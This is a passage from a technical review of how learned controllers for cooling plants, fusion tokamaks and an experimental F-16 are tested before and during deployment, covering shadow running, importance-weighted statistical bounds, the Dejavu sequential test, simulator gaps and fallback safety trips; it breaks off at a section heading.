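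*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a learned controller that a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane used at two sites to run chiller plants, which supply cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. The incumbent controller is a program of fixed rules called the Sequence of Operations. Each handover to BCOOLER begins with a form of shadow running, in which BCOOLER sends recommendations that the plant does not apply until an operator flips a switch.

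Service data can expose many faults before that switch. In the plant's records, Luo and colleagues found missing values, impossible readings, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those in the limits. A unit mismatch can disable a limit without any sign of trouble. For example, if water must stay at or below 45 degrees Fahrenheit and has warmed to 50, a Celsius sensor will report 10, which satisfies the limit.

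Replay and shadow running also show whether the candidate is fast enough and whether, in familiar states, it requests anything outside the production limits. BCOOLER, for example, has about a minute to decide. With only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations, which the limits reduce to about 100,000. Sometimes its limits contradicted each other and permitted no action, so it sent nothing.

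Disagreements between the candidate and the incumbent are harder to interpret, because each one may be a fault or an improvement. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER with the old rules, and several times they traced a difference to the limits themselves. The old rules had taken actions that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its list of limits had not forbidden them.

Some data faults were discovered only after BCOOLER had taken control, in a few cases because the plant had switched BCOOLER off. Shadow running also doesn't show the effects of the candidate's own commands, which is how the toy controller in the first section passed it.

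### Recorded road users do not react

Driverless cars illustrate the problem well because what happens on a road depends so much on how other people respond. Suppose a recording shows a test car travelling at 15 metres a second with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the replay, the candidate brakes at 3 metres per second squared because of a shadow on the road. If the replay keeps the test car on its recorded path, the braking has no effect, and testers learn only that the candidate commanded it. If they let a simulated car carry out the command, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and hits it after about 3.7 seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked too.

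Replaying recorded data can also pass an unsafe candidate, which is more dangerous than rejecting a safe one. Suppose the original car signalled and waited, and a driver in the next lane slowed down to let it in. In the replay, that gap opens at the recorded time however abruptly the candidate merges, so a manoeuvre that would cause a crash on a real road can pass. Once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the camera images also show the road from the wrong place.

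Developers can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones that react. The test then depends on a model of how people drive, which has its own simulation gap.

### Reweighting recorded runs

Importance weighting uses the incumbent's records to estimate how a candidate would perform, without a model of the machine. The earlier section on clean runs used it to correct for testing dangerous scenarios too often. Here it corrects for the difference between the incumbent's commands and the candidate's. It gives more weight to runs in which the incumbent happened to act as the candidate would, and less to the others.

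Suppose a run has a single tick and two possible commands. The incumbent picks the gentle one 80 per cent of the time and the hard one 20 per cent of the time, while the candidate would pick them 40 and 60 per cent of the time:

| Command | Recorded runs | Violations | Weight | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 800 | 8 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | 4 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 | 60 |

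The incumbent violated a limit in 28 of 1,000 runs, or 2.8 per cent. The weighted total is 64, so the candidate has an estimated violation rate of 6.4 per cent, even though it has never controlled the machine.

For a longer run, the weight is the product of the ratios at every tick:

w = Π (candidate's probability of the recorded command) / (incumbent's probability of it)

The probability of a whole run also depends on the probability of the machine's response to each command. These response probabilities are the same for both controllers, so they cancel when one run probability is divided by the other, and testers don't need to know them.

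The ratios multiply across ticks, as they do when disturbances are reweighted at every tick, so a ratio of 1.1 per tick becomes about 13,800 after 100 ticks. Even similar controllers can produce a ratio of 1.1. If the incumbent chooses between two commands at 50:50 and the candidate at 55:45, the ratio is 1.1 for one command and 0.9 for the other. In most runs these ratios largely cancel, but occasional large weights still make the estimate noisy. With runs of 100 ticks, testers need about 2.7 times as many runs as they would if the candidate were controlling the machine. With runs of 1,000 ticks, they need about 21,000 times as many. They need somewhat fewer runs if they weight each violation only by the ratios up to the tick where it occurs, since later commands can't have caused it.

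The incumbent must also vary its commands at random, and many deployed controllers don't. If the incumbent always sets the water to 42 degrees in a given state, it gives every other setting a probability of zero. The records then don't show what happens at 44 degrees in that state, and reweighting them can't supply the missing data for a candidate that would choose 44. Operators could add random variation to the incumbent's commands, but then they would be experimenting on the machine, if only slightly.

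### High-confidence policy improvement

A high estimate from weighted runs isn't enough to approve a candidate, because it may be due to luck. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) puts a lower confidence bound on a candidate's average score using only runs of other controllers. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses the bound to decide whether to replace a controller. Its method picks one promising candidate using a fifth of the recorded runs and tests it on the rest. If the lower bound on the candidate's score reaches a level the user has set, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. Testing on separate data avoids the bias that comes from screening many candidates on the same runs.

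They compare three ways to calculate the bound. The most cautious adds no further assumptions about the scores. It caps each weighted score at some number c and then subtracts, among other things,

7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where n is the number of test runs and δ the permitted error rate. With a cap of 100, 2,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this term alone takes 0.43 off a score that can't exceed 1. The other two ways are a t-test, which assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, and the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much the average varies. In 100,000 trials on artificial data with occasional very large values, the cautious bound never failed, although its design allowed 5 per cent of failures. The bootstrap failed about 5 per cent of the time, so it wasted much less data, but it can exceed the permitted rate on other data.

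The original paper also wrongly gave the chance of accepting at least one bad controller over k rounds as at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds, so a company that retrains its controller every week would lose the guarantee in less than five months.

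### Dejavu's test for a single candidate

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, set out to make the guarantee last through any number of updates. Their method, Dejavu, works as a loop:

1. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from the incumbent and penalising large differences from it, then freeze it.
2. Reweight the incumbent's recorded runs on the real machine, and calculate an upper bound on the candidate's average cost.
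3. If the bound is within the limit, promote the candidate to incumbent, discard the old runs and start again.
4. Otherwise, let the incumbent carry out more runs and recalculate the bound.
5. If the test uses up its data budget, or success becomes unlikely, refuse the candidate, but keep the runs for testing the next one.

The guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. An inaccurate simulator produces bad candidates, which fail the test or need more data to pass it.

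The cost of a run is a discounted sum over its ticks:

C = c(0) + γ·c(1) + γ²·c(2) + …

In the experiments, c is 1 at a tick with a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99. A controller counts as safe if its average C is at most a threshold ℓ. Brunke and colleagues would call this a soft constraint, and the discount weakens it further for late faults. With ℓ = 5, the overheating motor described earlier would pass easily. A controller that ran cleanly for 300 ticks and then violated the operating limit at every one of the next 700 would also count as safe, because its C would be only 4.9.

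To estimate the candidate's cost, Dejavu gives each recorded run the score

X = Σ γ^t · min(w(t), w_max) · c(t)

where w(t) is the product of the ratios up to tick t. The cap w_max is about 2.72 in the experiments, and it keeps a single run from dominating the estimate. But it can also make a dangerous candidate look safe. When Thomas and colleagues cap a weighted score, the candidate looks worse than it is, which is the cautious direction. Capping a weighted cost makes the candidate look better.

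The upper bound comes from an imaginary series of bets. Let Y be X divided by its largest possible value, so that Y lies between 0 and 1, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the average of Y is below m. After each run, the capital changes to

K(n) = K(n−1) · (1 + λ·(m − Y(n)))

where the size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier runs. If the true average is m or higher, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/a is at most a. Dejavu promotes the candidate when the capital reaches 1/a.

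Because the guarantee holds throughout the test, testers can check the result after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With the zero-failure bound, they had to fix the number of runs in advance.

The bound still needs a lot of data. In an experiment with a speed limit and ℓ = 5, the first test has a = 1.875 per cent, so the capital must grow to about 53. A run with no weighted cost multiplies the capital by at most 1.0094, so even a candidate that never incurs any cost needs at least 427 runs. A candidate whose cost is half the limit needs at least 850 on average. Dejavu collects up to 1,024 new runs per test, so it will refuse many safe candidates whose cost is close to the limit.

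### An error budget for endless updates

If each test had the same error rate, the rates would eventually add up to more than 100 per cent, as they do in the corrected bound for Thomas's method. Dejavu starts with a fixed total, 7.5 per cent in the experiments, and releases a smaller share of it for each new incumbent. Counting from k = 0, the shares are

1/((k+1)(k+2)) = 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …

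Each share equals 1/(k+1) − 1/(k+2), so neighbouring terms cancel and the infinite series sums to 1. The first incumbent's share is 3.75 per cent, the second's is 1.25 per cent and the hundredth's is 0.0007 per cent. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/a, so, all else equal, a test at the hundredth share needs about 3.6 times as many runs as one at the first.

Dejavu reduces this problem by passing the error rate of a successful test on to the next incumbent's tests. The proof allows this reuse. If the promoted candidate was safe, its test did not make the error that the rate was set aside for. If it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests can't make it fail again. With an unbroken series of promotions, the error rate per test settles at about 4.8 per cent instead of shrinking towards zero.

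After a refusal, the next candidate is tested on the same recorded runs, so the tests are no longer independent. Dejavu therefore sets the error rates for every possible test of an incumbent's successors before that incumbent's first recorded run. It reserves part of the 3.75 per cent share for later candidates, which leaves 1.875 per cent for the first test. Tangri and Calliess prove that the chance of ever deploying an unsafe controller is at most 7.5 per cent plus the chance that the first controller was unsafe. They limit the chance that the first controller was unsafe to 2.5 per cent by testing it on its own runs, so the total is at most 10 per cent.

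### Assumptions and experiments

The proof doesn't apply if engineers train or choose a candidate using data from the current incumbent or the results of earlier tests against it. Most engineers would naturally examine a refusal, find the simulator's mistake and retrain the candidate, which would break this condition. They can use data from earlier incumbents. The proof also requires independent runs, a fixed distribution of starting states and a machine that doesn't change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run without resets and change over time.

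They ran all their experiments in simulation. For each task, they trained candidates in one version of a simulator and used an altered version to stand in for the production machine.

| Task | What counts as a violation | Cost limit | How "production" differs | Production ticks used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot | speed above 3.21 m/s | 5 | actuator gain 10–30% higher, less damping | 9.57 million |
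| PointGoal, a robot driving to a target | entering a hazard | 8 | the same, plus a delay of one tick | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake, a walk across a 4 × 4 grid | stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | success parameter 0.30–0.40 instead of 0.50 | 0.80 million |

At 50 ticks a second, 9.57 million ticks would take a real robot about 53 hours, which is feasible. A cooling plant that ticks every five minutes would need 91 years.

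The proof also assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. Some did in the experiments, so the guarantee does not strictly cover those runs. The average capped weight, which would be 1 if the cap never applied, was 0.98 on IcyLake, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.80 on the running task. If it were 0.80 at every tick, the test could understate a candidate's cost by as much as 20, four times the limit. The true error is probably much smaller, because weights start near 1 and early ticks count most.

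Another unresolved point is the allowance for costs after the last recorded tick. It is negligible for runs of 1,000 ticks. On IcyLake, with 100 ticks, the paper's formula gives 36.6, so no candidate could meet a limit of 1.4. Presumably Tangri and Calliess left the allowance out because the task ends after those 100 ticks.

The better evidence for Dejavu comes from directly measuring the true cost of every controller it deployed, over at least 256 further production runs each, and repeating the whole process 20 times per task. The paper reports that Dejavu kept within its error budget on all three tasks. It plots the share of repetitions with an unsafe incumbent but does not give a count of false promotions. Twenty repetitions are too few to confirm a 10 per cent bound, because even with no unsafe deployments the zero-failure bound would be 14 per cent.

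Dejavu also earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. Thomas and colleagues' method was safe, but its controllers hardly improved. On the two robot tasks, its data budget allowed about 30 tests at an error rate of 7.5 per cent each, so the summed error bound passed 100 per cent, and no longer guaranteed anything, well before the last test. A method that learned directly in production earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit. SPiDR trains cautious controllers in simulation and deploys them without a test. It stayed safe, but only after Tangri and Calliess had tuned its caution with trial runs in each production environment.

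When the incumbent controller is randomised, runs are short and data is plentiful, Dejavu offers a better guarantee than its predecessor, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a physical machine.

### Learning to run a cooling plant from its records

These conditions didn't hold at the cooling plants, where Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records from an existing controller that followed fixed rules. They trained ten neural networks to predict the plant's energy use and 24 safety-related readings over the next 15 minutes for any combination of settings. Their controller, BCOOLER, rejects settings predicted to push a reading past its limit, with a margin for disagreement among the networks, and then usually chooses the settings with the lowest predicted energy use. It can always satisfy another 59 limits because they apply directly to the settings,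 but whether the readings stay within their limits depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

The first networks predicted the records well, but their predictions did not depend on the settings. The old rules had rarely varied the settings, so weather and building load were enough for accurate predictions. A controller that chooses settings by their predicted effects cannot use such a network.

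Ordinary prediction error didn't reveal this, so the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. In one test, they took a recorded state with two chillers running, changed the number to one, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from the records. At a cooling load of about 200 tons, two chillers use more energy than one, while at 800 tons they use less. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and used the average error on them as the main criterion for deploying a new model. Some changes that reduced this error increased the ordinary prediction error. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds a similar gap across its field, where researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy a plant saves.

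Some relationships still didn't appear in the models until the team trained only on data from BCOOLER's own time in control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. BCOOLER tries a promising but uncertain action 5 per cent of the time, which made the data varied enough to train the networks. The team retrained the model each day with the latest data.

This exploration would not have made importance weighting practical. Suppose yesterday's model and today's rank different settings highest in some state. Today's controller picks its top-ranked setting at least 95 per cent of the time, and yesterday's picked that setting at most 5 per cent of the time, so the importance ratio is at least 19 after a single tick. The team's tests checked whether a model had learned sensible physics, but they couldn't bound how often the resulting controller would violate a limit.

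As a safeguard, the plant returned to its old control rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. People on either side could also switch BCOOLER off. After a manual shutdown, it could not resume control until Trane flipped the switch again.

### The savings and how they were measured

Luo and colleagues measured energy savings by alternating daily between BCOOLER and the old rules for three months at each site. They dropped the first two hours after every handover, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at a university and 13 per cent less at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The old rules were a fairly strong baseline because the team had tuned them beforehand.

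No single candidate produced the 13 per cent saving, because the team retrained the model daily and fixed software during the trial. The trials also took place between the hot and cold seasons. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near capacity and there is less to optimise, so a full summer might lower the average.

The safety results are less precise. BCOOLER kept the readings within their limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the old rules. Both controllers sometimes broke limits that the team had set too tightly, and the team then worked with Trane to relax them. That was probably reasonable, since the building's managers had never had to write their limits as formulas before, but it changed the standard for passing during the test.

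Google's own data centres had gone through a longer advisory stage. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system developed in 2016 that recommended actions for human operators to check and carry out. Unlike in shadow running, the operators acted on some of the advice, so the records included its effects. The operators found the work too laborious and asked for automatic control. In the later system, software in the cloud checks each action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a limit, the plant moves smoothly to a neutral state. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

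Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. They measured it against the plants' historical performance, which gives weaker evidence than a comparison on alternating days because changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the improvement. They describe the system as safe and dependable but don't report the number of violations or handbacks.

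MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40 per cent from the earlier advisory system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised that figure because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre, from a controller trained entirely on recorded data.

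*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still uses the work of Luo and colleagues as its main case for learned control of commercial cooling, and describes that work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. The survey leaves out Google's data centres because it found no public primary source confirming that their controller used reinforcement learning, though Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to Google's. Engineers would learn more about safety from a long service record with published counts of violations and handbacks than from another energy figure.

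## Case reports from fusion machines

Fusion laboratories have no long service records for learned controllers either, but they have described in detail how they test a controller before its first live run. Their machine is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields keep a plasma, a hot and electrically charged gas, away from the walls. The controllers in this section mostly drive the coils that determine the plasma's position, shape and current. Researchers often stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma holds its heat better, but it also drifts up or down faster and faster unless the coils keep correcting it. If control fails, the plasma can hit the wall and lose its energy almost at once. This event, called a disruption, can seriously damage a large machine. One experiment, from forming the plasma to shutting it down, is called a discharge.

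### Simulated runs for the TCV tokamak

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained neural networks to control TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high. Ten thousand times a second, a network reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils. A conventional controller does this with several feedback loops and a separate program that calculates the plasma's shape.

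Most simulated runs lasted one second, or 10,000 ticks, but those for an experiment with two separate plasmas in the vessel lasted 0.2 seconds. Each run began at the moment when the network would take over, in a state that the team had reconstructed from an earlier real discharge. This avoids the mismatch in starting states that UniLab warns about.

The team built the operating limits into the simulator as conditions that end a run. If a coil current exceeded its maximum, for example, the simulation stopped and the network received a large penalty. The simulator took five steps per tick, with the command held constant, and checked the conditions at every step, so a run that lasted the full second passed 50,000 checks. Checking between ticks catches a current that exceeds its limit and comes back before the next command, a brief violation that PickNik's sampled checks can miss. The conditions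 train the network to stay within the limits, but they exist only in simulation, and nothing in the network enforces the limits on the real machine.

Degrave and colleagues fitted other parts of the simulator to data from TCV. They measured the delay and noise in the sensor signals during a steady phase of operation, and the delay and constant voltage offset of the power supplies. For each simulated run, they added another random offset and drew random values for the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current distribution. These values stayed fixed throughout the run and the network didn't receive them, so it had to learn commands that worked across the whole range.

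*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same laboratories, reports that one simulated second takes about five hours on a single processor core. In 2022 the team ran up to 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel for training. With that many, the 2,995 clean runs needed to bound the failure rate at 0.1 per cent would have taken about five hours. The team monitored the network's performance in simulation before deployment, but the paper doesn't report a number of clean test runs.

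### Fifty microseconds per tick

Each control cycle on TCV lasts 100 microseconds, and signal processing and data logging take up half of it. That leaves 50 microseconds for the network, which has about 266,000 weights. At roughly one multiplication per weight, the processor has to do more than 5 billion multiplications a second.

Degrave and colleagues chose a network small enough to fit in the fast cache memory of the control computer's processor. They removed the parts used only in training, such as the random variation in the network's commands, and compiled the rest into a program with the table of targets for the discharge. The control computer has a different type of processor from the training hardware, so the network had to be accurate enough there as well as fast enough.

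The team then timed every compiled program with an automated benchmark before using it, to check that it met the deadline consistently. A program with a good average time could still overrun on one tick in 10,000, which would mean an average of one late command in every one-second discharge. Because the targets are part of the program, changing them means compiling and benchmarking a new program.

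### The first discharges

Every discharge began with TCV's conventional controller, which formed the plasma and held its position and current. At a preset time, the network took over all 19 coils. In the first demonstration, it took over after 0.0872 seconds, raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma, moved it vertically by 10 centimetres, and then lowered the current to 70 kiloamperes for a safe shutdown. The team didn't adjust any network's weights between simulation and hardware.

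One experiment used a particle beam to heat the plasma, which raises its pressure. The team first ran a discharge with the same network and targets but no heating, to test everything else before adding the heat. This was also a small check on repeatability, since the two discharges should look alike until the heating starts, and they did.

The errors below are root-mean-square averages over time:

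| Experiment | Error in plasma current | Error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demonstration | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Very tall plasma | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape planned for the ITER reactor, with heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Reversed D shape | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", with two crossing points in the magnetic field | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

Degrave and colleagues had described 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres as a reasonable aim, and all five experiments met it. The network also held the two separate plasmas for the full 0.2 seconds. The tall plasma was probably the hardest test of stability. Its vertical drift grew at about 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected error would grow by 15 per cent each tick and double in five ticks.

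The shape figures come from a reconstruction that is typically accurate to about 1 centimetre, so differences of a few millimetres between experiments don't mean much. An average over time can also hide a brief excursion towards the wall.

### Power supplies that stuck at zero

TCV's power supplies can get stuck and deliver no current for an extended period when the current in a coil changes direction and the controller requests too low a voltage. The simulator's simple model of delays and offsets leaves out this fault, so simulated runs could not have revealed it.

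The team left the fault out of the simulator and changed the training score to penalise coil currents near zero. The network learned to command higher voltages when it reversed a current, which avoided stuck coils on the real machine. The team also penalised plasma states that the simulator represents poorly, or ended the run when they occurred.

Training a network to avoid regions where the simulator is inaccurate often takes less work than making the simulator accurate everywhere, but it only works for faults that someone already knows about. The pass rule should also include the time each simulated run spends in those regions, because a run that lingers near zero current may look perfect and still fail on the machine.

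### Better in simulation, worse on the machine

In some experiments the plasma settled slightly off target. Conventional controllers remove this steady-state error by adding up past errors and correcting for the total. The 2022 network could not do this because each command depended only on the current inputs.

Tracey and colleagues gave the network one more input, the average error in plasma current since the start of the run:

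ē(t) = (e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)) / t

In simulation, this considerably reduced the steady error in current but slightly increased the shape error. They didn't report testing it on hardware. One possible weakness is that the average responds slowly late in a run. After 10,000 ticks without error, a new error has to last more than 1,100 ticks before the average reaches a tenth of that error's size.

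They did test another change on TCV. The original training score gave full marks to any shape error below a small tolerance, and the new one gave full marks only for zero error. Three networks then had to hold a simple plasma still for one second:

| Network | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Retrained with newer software | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
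| Retrained with the stricter score | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The network with the lowest error in simulation came second on the machine, where its error was almost five times as large. The last two networks had one discharge each and differed by less than 2 millimetres, so their order could be due to chance. But the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and Tracey and colleagues plausibly suggest that the stricter network may have performed worse because of this. Its error was small at first and grew during the discharge. They conclude that reducing the simulated error further would bring little benefit for this task.

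A second experiment used the snowflake shape and a score that emphasised the position of its two crossing points. The error in their position fell from 3.46 to 0.27 centimetres in simulation, and from 3.66 to 1.74 centimetres on TCV. But 0.58 seconds after the handover, the vertical oscillations grew and the plasma disrupted. The 1.74-centimetre error covers only the period before control was lost, so this network looks better than its predecessor if the disruption is ignored. An engineer comparing controllers by tracking error would also need to know how many discharges ended early.

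### DIII-D and conditions outside training

*Demonstration of Reconstruction-Free Static Magnetic Control of DIII-D Plasma with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar controller for DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The network reads magnetic sensors and coil currents and commands 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. The first two networks used 56 magnetic probes and 38 wire loops. Two later ones used fewer, down to 46 probes and 23 loops.

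The simulated runs started from states taken from real discharges, with between 119 and 2,230 states depending on the network. For the first two networks, the team varied the starting temperatures, the plasma's impurity level and the coil currents, and added noise to the sensor readings at every tick. The team didn't simulate external heating, so the plasma cooled during every run and the networks trained mostly at low pressure.

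The team expanded the test on the machine in stages. They let the network take over late in the discharge to avoid disturbing other scientists' experiments. In the first test, it had control for half a second while a conventional loop kept correcting the vertical position 20,000 times a second. In the next discharge, it had control for three seconds. The team switched off the conventional loop partway through, and the quality of control didn't change.

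The three-second test was also longer than the training runs, which lasted at most one second. The network sent a command every millisecond in simulation but every quarter of a millisecond on DIII-D, so it sent at most 1,000 commands in a training run and 12,000 during the discharge. The paper doesn't discuss whether the faster rate made any difference.

The missing heating clearly affected control. Errors in the shape and centre of the plasma stayed below 2 centimetres at low pressure but grew as the pressure rose. In the three-second discharge, which had more heating than the reference case, the centre stayed on target but the outer edge of the plasma moved significantly closer to the wall. Another network, trained on a plasma with only short 2-megawatt pulses of heating, kept control under a continuous 7.5 megawatts, but with larger errors, which disappeared once the heating stopped.

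The team trained the two later networks with measured temperature and density profiles, which they multiplied by a random factor of up to 4 and held constant during each run. These networks kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of its target and did equally well at every pressure tested. They also had a different reference discharge and different sensors, so the new training method may not explain the whole improvement. The height of the field's crossing point remained about 4 centimetres off, probably because the team hadn't varied the current at the plasma's edge during training.

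Subbotin and colleagues also give error statistics for 11 discharges, but only for the last 100 milliseconds of the network's control in each, to exclude transient effects. These statistics describe accuracy after the plasma has settled. A pass rule for safety would need the largest deviation at any tick, including during transients.

Each network also works with only one wiring of the coils. Operators can change the wiring between discharges by moving connections on a panel, after which the test results no longer apply.

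### Predictions made before the discharge

So far, success has meant that the plasma followed its targets closely. In a stricter test, the researchers would also predict what the machine will do before they run the experiment. They can adjust a later simulation until it fits the results, but a prediction could turn out to be wrong when the experiment is run.

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, did this for the rampdown, the phase at the end of a discharge when operators lower the plasma current. This phase is dangerous because the plasma can disrupt. In one campaign at JET, a large tokamak in Britain, most disruptions came during termination, and increasing the plasma current by about 15 per cent raised the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20 to 50 per cent.

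Researchers trained a model of the TCV tokamak that combines physics equations with small neural networks. The training data covered 311 past rampdowns, only five of them near the high-performance conditions they wanted to test. They then used reinforcement learning to find a schedule for the current, shape and heating that would avoid disruption across many simulated variations. The schedule depends only on time, and TCV's existing control system carries it out. The experiment therefore tests a learned model and a learned schedule, but not a learned feedback controller.

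An early schedule failed because the simulated variations did not include a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall. The error made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast, and the plasma disrupted. Wang and colleagues then added random gap errors to the training runs. In a later discharge with similar gap errors, the instability hardly changed.

For the prediction test, the researchers raised the plasma current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes, where they had no rampdown data. Before the discharges, they calculated the expected ranges of the plasma's energy, density and other quantities. The paper doesn't report that they published these predictions in advance, which would have let outsiders check them.

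Both discharges ended safely, below the target current of 40 kiloamperes. In one, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range. In the other, they strayed further because the heating beam lost power and the rampdown began with an instability that the model doesn't include. The second discharge is evidence that the schedule can tolerate unexpected conditions, but not that the model is accurate. Setting beforehand what fraction of the data must fall within the range would have made the test even stricter.

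### Results from 2026

The newer work covers more kinds of control. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), whose first author, Sorokin, also worked on the DIII-D networks, covers plasma shapes that change over time and control from different subsets of the sensors. Researchers on Britain's MAST Upgrade tokamak used neural networks for part of the shape-control calculation. They first published a closed-loop simulation test, in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026), and then a hardware demonstration a few months later under the same main title.

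*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping in experiments on TCV. Its evidence that a single network can adapt to many shapes comes from simulation, and it leaves routine operation to future work.

SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* describes PACMAN, software that combines several machine-learning models in one control loop. The loop takes about 20 milliseconds and checks the measurements for errors. PACMAN has completed five experiments. A Russian-language article, *Термоядерный реактор в США предсказал нестабильность плазмы за 200 миллисекунд* (2026), identifies the machine as DIII-D and says that operators set the goals and rely on hard limits to protect the equipment.

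According to the same article, PACMAN predicted an instability 200 milliseconds ahead in one experiment and prevented it. Prevention is difficult to establish from a single discharge, because if the instability never appears, the prediction may have been a false alarm. The researchers would need to compare this discharge with similar ones in which PACMAN makes the prediction but does not act on it, as in shadow running.

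### Few discharges, on machines that can survive failure

These experiments involve very few discharges. Wang and colleagues used nine, including two to fix an old software problem, and the last five all ended at low current and energy. Five successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The actual evidence is weaker, because the team retrained the model and changed the schedule along the way, and successes before a change don't count towards the changed system. Wang and colleagues urge caution about their statistics. Even if all 11 discharges in the DIII-D statistics had been free of violations, they would rule out only failure rates above 24 per cent at the same confidence.

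Researchers also choose which discharges to publish. Tracey's 2023 slides on the TCV project, *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, include an early discharge labelled 0.024 seconds and a later one labelled 0.55 seconds. Tracey writes that deployment "mostly just worked", but also that the team had to revise the training score several times and upgrade the simulator before a controller succeeded. The networks in the 2022 paper needed no adjustment on the machine, but the method had already benefited from earlier attempts on it. Without a count of those attempts, nobody can calculate how often a newly trained network fails on its first discharge.

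TCV can risk such attempts because its plasmas carry only about 150 kiloamperes. ITER is designed for 15 million amperes, a hundred times as much, and a disruption there could cause damage and long delays. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For a machine that can't tolerate them, they recommend a protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller. Subbotin and colleagues suggest using the range of conditions covered in training as the boundary of normal operation, with machine protection taking over outside it. Neither paper tests a handover from the learned controller to a fallback or protection system.

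## Case reports from aircraft

None of the fusion teams tested a handover from a learned controller to a fallback, which is the main protection on the X-62A VISTA. This aircraft is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to imitate other aircraft and try out experimental flight controls. It has flown learned controllers since December 2022, with a human safety pilot on board.

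### Safety trips on the X-62A

According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft's safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a safety trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s. In 2022, engineers upgraded the aircraft's computers to run machine-learning models but did not change the safety trips.

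*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the trips confine experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle. This leaves the safety pilot room to recover after a trip, which matters because a trip doesn't end the danger at once. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things still look bad at first and then slowly improve.

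The room a pilot needs to recover depends on what the controller was doing when the trip fired. Suppose a trip fires 1,000 feet above an altitude floor, and the recovery slows the descent by 100 feet per second every second. An aircraft descending at 400 feet per second loses 800 feet and stays above the floor. At 600 feet per second, it loses 1,800 feet and drops below it. Engineers therefore have to set trip limits for the fastest approach a controller could make, or make the limits depend on speed.

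### From simulation to a dogfight

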